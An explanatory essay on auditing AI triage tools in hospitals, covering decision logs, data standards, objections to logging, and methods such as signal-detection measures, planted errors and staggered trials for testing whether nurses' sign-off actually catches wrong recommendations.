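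The investigator then reruns version 4.2.1 with the stored inputs and gets 9% again, which rules out a display error. She changes the breathing rate from 22 to 16 and the risk drops to 5%, below the limit. So the breathing rate decided the recommendation, and the most useful check would have been to count the breaths again after the patient had sat for a few minutes. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) recommends a similar experiment for AI agents that order tests, removing results from the chart to see which ones the agent was relying on. The paper's system stores the available evidence and the probability of each option at every stage, so reviewers can go through a missed diagnosis step by step.

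The nurse had planned to recheck the patient at 14:20, but the chart contains no vital signs between 14:01 and the collapse. One nurse was responsible for 23 waiting patients. The override may still have been a misjudgement, since the hospital's limit put this patient at level 2. But at a 9% risk, about 91 of every 100 such patients would not have needed critical care. The missed recheck is the failure the hospital can most easily prevent. It could have the software remind somebody when a recheck is overdue.

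### Safety files, general practice and data standards

Other proposals cover parts of the record that MedLog leaves open. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes using explanations as evidence in the hazard logs and safety cases that English health organisations must already keep. The paper sets out five checkpoints, from identifying hazards before launch to monitoring the tool in use. In a simulated example, combined SHAP values show that a sepsis model relies heavily on age and white cell count and too little on breathing rate and lactate. The safety officer records this as a hazard, and the developers retrain the model.

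This is a good use of SHAP values, because a safety officer has time to examine a pattern across thousands of patients. Gigiu also treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance and bias. The last checkpoint, which looks for changes in the explanations over time, is the weakest. It would raise some false alarms, because retraining alone can reorder overlapping inputs. Monitoring the inputs directly is more reliable. Noori and colleagues describe how the Israeli provider Clalit noticed a shift in one blood test's values in 2023 and traced it to a new testing kit. Gigiu's proposal has not been tried on a live system.

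For general practice, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, recommend a display with a short list of the main reasons for urgency, an indicator of uncertainty, an "override required" prompt for high-risk borderline cases, and safety-netting text (what patients should watch for and when to seek help again) that matches the rationale. Safety-netting matters more in general practice than in an emergency department because the patient is at home, where staff can't check on them in person. The log should therefore include the text sent to the patient. Alamoudi and colleagues also want near-identical inputs to produce the same rationale, which a practice could check by rerunning stored cases with trivial changes.

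The general practice recommendations include reporting accuracy by age, ethnicity, language and deprivation, and investigating if the share of urgent patients identified differs between groups by more than five percentage points. A log can supply these figures only if it is linked to those characteristics. In a group of 80 urgent patients, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a five-point gap between small groups could be due to chance. In Bern, a large gap in accuracy between the sexes appeared in one 18-day period and then shrank, probably because few patients were involved. The recommendations are reasoned opinion, and there is little evidence to test them against. Of 22 studies in one review of AI triage, none used real patient data from general practice.

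*Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses an opaque model to find tumours on scans. The doctor first tells the patient the reasons for the result, its likely impact, who is responsible, and how safe and accurate the system is. Details about the data and fairness follow on paper or in an app. The reasons include how the medical team used the result in reaching the diagnosis. A hospital can't explain that months later unless somebody recorded it. The first judgement and the reason in the sample entry would provide that record.

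Health-data standards address a more basic problem: a triage level loses its history when it is copied into another system. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for the widely used FHIR format for exchanging health records, requires a label on any item that AI produced or altered. A doctor at another hospital, or another model, could then tell that the level was not purely a nurse's judgement. But the label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the item. That information belongs in a fuller provenance record, which is optional and can list the model version, the inputs and the person who verified the output. Since an earlier draft, HL7 has made the label compulsory and added a way to state how certain the AI's conclusion is.

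Radiology has gone further in recording review. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) specifies how software stores a reviewer's assessment of each AI finding, including findings the reviewer rejected, modified or added. Rejected findings disappear from the clinical view but remain available for quality checks, as an audit of overrides requires. The standard applies only to imaging data, and it doesn't cover how a reviewer should judge a finding or what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's result.

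### Objections to keeping such a log

The most practical objection is that nurses have no time for more clicks. In a study of Kenyan primary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), visits took a median of 16.43 minutes with an AI that gave feedback and 13.01 without it. The gap widened as the AI raised more concerns, so clinicians probably spent most of the extra time responding to the advice rather than keeping records. They also made fewer treatment errors with the feedback than without it in visits of the same length. Still, an extra three and a half minutes would make a five-minute triage about 70% longer.

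A log can take far less time than that, because the software can fill in almost every field. The nurse already enters the vital signs and a triage level, so she only has to tap a reason when she and the tool disagree. In the earlier example they disagreed about 264 patients in 1,000, so a department with 200 patients a day would have about 53 disagreements. At five seconds each, that is under five minutes a day for the whole department. Free-text reasons would take much longer and should be optional.

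Privacy is a harder problem, since the log duplicates sensitive information and records how each clinician behaves. Noori and colleagues recommend the same protection as for health records, with coded identities, restricted access and a record of who looks at the log. They note that attackers could also use large numbers of inputs and outputs to copy a vendor's model or work out whose data trained it. They propose keeping MedLog outside the legal medical record, which reduces exposure but could make it harder for patients to obtain the entry about themselves. A hospital that does this should put at least the doctor's summary in the chart.

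Staff may reasonably see the log as surveillance, because it records their response times and every time they disagreed with the tool and turned out to be wrong. If managers set targets for any of this, nurses will game them. A minimum review time, for instance, would lead them to leave the screen open while they do something else. Noori and colleagues expect this and advise deciding in advance how the hospital will analyse the records. They also want clinicians strongly represented on the body that governs the log. Routine reports could use departmental totals, with a nurse's identity available only in a formal investigation. In a small department, though, anyone with the rota can work out who was on duty.

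The legal objection to a detailed record is that it gives a patient's lawyer more evidence to use. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability*, an article for American physicians, advises them to document clinical decisions independently of the AI tool. Recording the clinician's first judgement and reason in their own words fits that advice. Fear of being on record may also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with the tool, as the small chest X-ray experiment suggested. But the override itself will be on record whatever the hospital does, and the additional fields mostly help the nurse by showing the queue, the missing medication list and the planned recheck. The hospital has more to lose, and may prefer not to record that one nurse was looking after 23 patients.

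Finally, a stored rationale may be false. "Raised by: breathing rate, heart failure" looks like evidence of how the tool reached level 2, and it looks more authoritative in an official file than it did on the screen. But if a language model wrote that text, it may have little to do with how the tool reached its output. The log should therefore name the method that produced the rationale and label it as text the nurse saw, since it is reliable evidence of what might have influenced her. To find out what affected the model's output, an investigator has to rerun the model with changed inputs, so the original inputs and the archived model version are more useful than any stored explanation.

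## How to test whether sign-off is a real check

A hospital that relies on a nurse's signature as a safeguard needs to find out whether she would have stopped a wrong recommendation. A good log lets an investigator reconstruct one decision, but it doesn't show this.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to reduce the risks of an AI system. The person needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and what to do about it), self-control (the ability to decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). At triage, the nurse therefore needs the power to change the outcome, information that didn't come from the model, the time and skill to use it, and a reason to try.

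A triage nurse can nearly always enter a different level, but that may be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to make a difference. If every room is full and patients at levels 2 and 3 wait for the same doctor in order of arrival, moving a patient from level 3 to level 2 doesn't get them seen sooner. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. A department could do this by comparing waiting times after upward overrides with those of similar patients whose level nobody changed.

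The nurse at the desk has plenty of independent information, because she can see the patient's skin and hear how he speaks. A senior nurse who sits in an office and checks the model's recommendations has much less, because she sees mostly the same data the model used. She is therefore likely to make the same mistakes.

Time and skill are easier to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes comparing the time reviewers have with the time a competent person needs, and regularly testing how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. It also recommends scheduled practice without the AI, since a nurse who rarely assigns a triage level herself may get worse at it.

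Of the conditions for a real check, hospitals most easily undermine the clinician's motivation to catch and reject bad outputs. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after each override will sometimes let a bad output stand because they doubt they can justify rejecting it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a Polish employment service whose advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into three groups. The advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

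Meeting such conditions may still not be enough. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Seven asked for "meaningful" oversight and suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green argues that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree but tend to do so in the wrong cases, and that neither explanations nor training cures over-reliance. Much of this evidence concerns judges, police and lay people, who have less independent information than a nurse with the patient in front of her. But it is still a good reason to measure which errors reviewers catch instead of assuming that these conditions make their checks effective.

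### Two nurses with the same override rate

How often nurses override the tool is as ambiguous a measure as the acceptance rate, because it is just 100% minus that rate. Green notes that some European guidance nevertheless treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which makes a higher override rate look like better oversight.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two nurses each review all 1,000 and override 50. One picks her overrides at random, and the other checks the patients.

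| | No review | Random overrides | Careful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 0 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 | 47.5 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions left | 50 | 95 | 20 |

Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, about 5% of the random overrides catch an error. The first nurse leaves the other 47.5 errors in place and adds 47.5 of her own, so her patients would be better off if she accepted every recommendation. The second nurse removes more than half of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's error rate. That would expose a nurse who never overrides a fallible tool, but both of these nurses would pass because both rates are 5%.

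The example assumes that an override always corrects a wrong recommendation and always makes a right one wrong. With five levels, an override may only reduce an error. If the tool recommends level 4 for a patient who belongs at level 2, a nurse who chooses level 3 is closer but still wrong. When an override makes a right recommendation wrong, the harm also depends on its direction, since over-triage usually does less harm than under-triage. A department should therefore count upward and downward overrides separately.

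### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, where the signal to be picked out from noise is a wrong recommendation. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the nurse overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones. The careful nurse has a hit rate of 80% (40 of 50) and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% (10 of 950), while the random nurse has a rate of 5% for both.

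Neither rate is enough by itself. A nurse who overrode all 1,000 recommendations would have a perfect hit rate, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It gives the standard formulas that combine the two rates:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the nurse tells wrong recommendations from right ones. It is 0.84 + 2.31 = 3.15 for the careful nurse and 0 for the random one. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the nurse is to override, and is 0.73 for the careful nurse.

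Suppose a manager starts to question every override, and the careful nurse becomes more reluctant to override the tool. Her sensitivity is still 3.15, but she now overrides only 2 right recommendations and catches about 31 wrong ones. After her review, 21 decisions are still wrong, almost the same as before, but nine more of the tool's errors reach patients. More training wouldn't help, because she can still recognise the errors. The manager has to make it safer for her to override them.

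*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a stricter count, which includes only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. This restriction matters because accepting an obvious recommendation takes no judgement. (The paper also labels the rates the other way round, so that a hit means accepting correct advice.) Suppose the careful nurse at first disagreed with 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations but overrode only 40. Of the ten she accepted, she had rightly doubted five and had made the same mistake as the tool on the other five. Encouraging her to trust her own judgement could prevent only the five errors she had doubted.

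### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations require knowing which recommendations were wrong, which nobody knows at triage. A hospital can use later outcomes, have experts triage a sample of cases again, or test nurses on simulated cases.

Outcomes are the easiest evidence to collect because the hospital already records them, but they are poor evidence about one patient. Most patients with a 9% risk never need critical care, so a good outcome doesn't show that level 2 was wrong. Treatment also changes outcomes. A patient whom the nurse moved up may get antibiotics early and recover, which makes the override look unnecessary. Across hundreds of overrides, though, a hospital can see whether the patients whom nurses moved up fared worse than those whose level they didn't change.

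Expert re-triage gives a reference triage level for each sampled patient. Experienced nurses read what the record contained at triage and assign a level without seeing the recommendation, the original decision or the outcome. If they knew that the patient had collapsed, the warning signs would seem more obvious than they were. Two experts should work separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts never meet the patient, so if the first nurse reacted to grey, sweating skin but didn't write it down, her justified override will look like a mistake.

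The sample must include accepted recommendations, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements for this reason. The sample must also be large, because 100 acceptances would contain about one error for the careful nurse and five for the random one, while 20 would often contain none for either.

In simulated cases the hospital plants the errors, so it can calculate the hit rate directly, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few errors. If nurses catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true hit rate is about 67% to 89%. If one nurse catches 8 of 10, the interval is about 49% to 94%, so the hospital can use the test to assess a department but hardly an individual. The simulated cases must also include many correct recommendations, or the false-alarm rate will be just as uncertain.

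Reviewers probably perform better in simulations than at work, because they know it is a test, have no queue and, as in the experiments on sign-off, see errors far more often. Spreading a few simulated cases over ordinary shifts would be more realistic than testing reviewers for an afternoon in a training room.

A checklist would be much easier to use than these empirical tests, which require time and expertise. It also isn't clear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a hypothetical checklist that covers whether staff have received training and whether the system has a stop button. But a hospital could tick every box while its nurses caught no errors. The paper suggests using the checklist first and testing where its results are unclear.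 For triage, a hospital should test even where the results are clear if its safety case depends on nurses catching errors.

### Planting errors in live care

Airports already plant errors during real work. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The practice keeps screeners alert and measures their performance.

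Attaching a false "level 4" to a real patient with sepsis could delay her treatment, whereas missing a fictional weapon endangers nobody. The software could remove most of the danger by revealing the planted error as soon as the nurse clicked "accept", before the level took effect. This wouldn't help if the software failed or the nurse had already turned to somebody else. The patient would also still be part of a test she hadn't agreed to. Nurses who knew that some recommendations were deliberate fakes might also start rejecting good ones.

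Fictional patients avoid the worst of these problems, and they are practical wherever nurses review records instead of seeing patients, as with online requests in general practice. At a front desk, they have to be used in separate exercises, and the department must provide cover for the nurses taking part. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when, and the results shouldn't count against individuals. Planting a false downgrade on a real patient is hard to justify when a simulated patient can test the same skill.

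### Testing people whose habits change

A test in the first week may be a poor guide to the sixth month, since nurses may come to trust the tool too much, tire of its alerts or learn its weaknesses. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 dealt with such changes. It defines four effects that a trial should separate. In this invented example, a department compares four groups of nurses on one day, six months after introducing the tool.

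| Nurses' experience of the tool | Patients given the correct level |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it throughout | 74% |
| Had it until yesterday | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, 74 − 80 = −6 points. They add up to the global effect of 4 points, the hospital's net gain from having the tool. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, so nurses who lose the tool do worse than nurses who never had it. A one-day trial would have measured only the 10-point gain.

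Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some staff to have the tool throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop using it on staggered dates. Six monthly periods would require 12 groups, so most departments would have to join with others. The design assumes that the tool stays the same and that one nurse's use of it doesn't affect another's decisions. The second assumption is doubtful among colleagues who share a queue and talk about the software.

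Showing or hiding each recommendation at random is simpler, and the Copenhagen trial did this with its cardiac arrest alerts. But the same people then make decisions with and without the recommendations, so the comparison is biased if using the tool has changed their habits.

A negative habituation effect could mean that nurses have started to accept everything or that they have started to ignore the tool. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Hit and false-alarm rates would also help, since growing deference lowers the hit rate and growing distrust raises the false-alarm rate.

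### Reviewing everything or reviewing some

A nurse might need 60 seconds to check a recommendation properly by comparing its inputs with the patient and reconsidering the triage level. For a department with 300 recommendations a day, that adds up to five hours. Triage itself takes 25 hours at five minutes per patient, so the checks would add a fifth to the work. If the department doesn't provide those hours, nurses will still sign all 300 recommendations but won't properly check most of them.

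The department could instead reserve the full minute for the recommendations most likely to need it. In the earlier example, the nurse and the tool disagreed about 264 patients in 1,000, or about 79 in 300. Around 61 of those 79 would be downgrades, which deserve attention first. Suppose the tool is also uncertain about another 30 patients, meaning the range around their predicted risk includes the limit between two levels, and the department adds 15 of the remaining patients at random.

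| | Review everything | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks a day | 300 | 124 |
| Time at 60 seconds each | 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Errors it tends to miss | Those that reviewers pass over in haste or boredom | Those that the nurse shares with a confident tool |

Selective review works only if the nurse records her own level first, since otherwise the software can't identify the disagreements. It also has a serious weakness, which is that it can miss errors the nurse and the tool share. In the earlier example, both failed to prioritise two critical patients in every 1,000, or about four a week in this department. If the tool was confident about all of them, the random sample would include one roughly every three weeks.

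The random sample therefore protects very few patients directly. Its purpose is to measure how often agreement is wrong, including for groups, such as frequent visitors, that the model treats badly even when its uncertainty is low. EDPS notes that reviewers usually look at a sample after the decision has taken effect, and recommends checking that the sample represents different groups of people. The department could take the sample while patients are still waiting, so that finding an error can still help them.

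### Should vigilance be the main safeguard?

Several writers think that hospitals ask too much of the person who signs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision, and facing liability if the AI was right. They argue that patients can't rely on this arrangement, and that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against depending on clinicians' watchfulness. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, want to shift liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

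Human review can also do harm when the tool is very good. Suppose the careful nurse keeps her hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but a new version of the tool makes only 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations. She catches 4 of them but changes about 10 correct recommendations to wrong ones, so about 11 decisions are wrong with her review, compared with 5 without it. Her review reduces errors only if the tool's error rate is above about 1.3%.

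Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues that makes this argument for medicine in general. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. They acknowledge that most of their evidence about medical AI comes from simulated cases. Two of the four authors have interests in AI companies. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it.

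For triage, the best reply is that some errors do more harm than others. The 4 errors the nurse catches may involve critically ill patients, while her 10 mistaken overrides may only give people priority they didn't need. She also has information that the tool never receives. Few hospitals can show that their triage tool errs as rarely as the new version in the example, and in the TriageGO study, the nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone. Removing the nurse's power to override would give up that benefit.

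This reply supports keeping sign-off, but not as the main safeguard. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that clinicians are poorly prepared to carry final responsibility. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he would give them clear, limited roles for now, with training and monitoring, and in the longer term have regulators evaluate whether AI systems are safe without constant supervision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly add layers of oversight above the person handling each case, so that others look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or restrict the system.

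A hospital can use test results to limit how much its safety case relies on sign-off. If its nurses caught 40 of 50 planted errors, it should plan for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 67%, and assume that they will miss a third of the tool's errors. If that many missed errors would be unacceptable, the hospital has to improve the tool or restrict its use.
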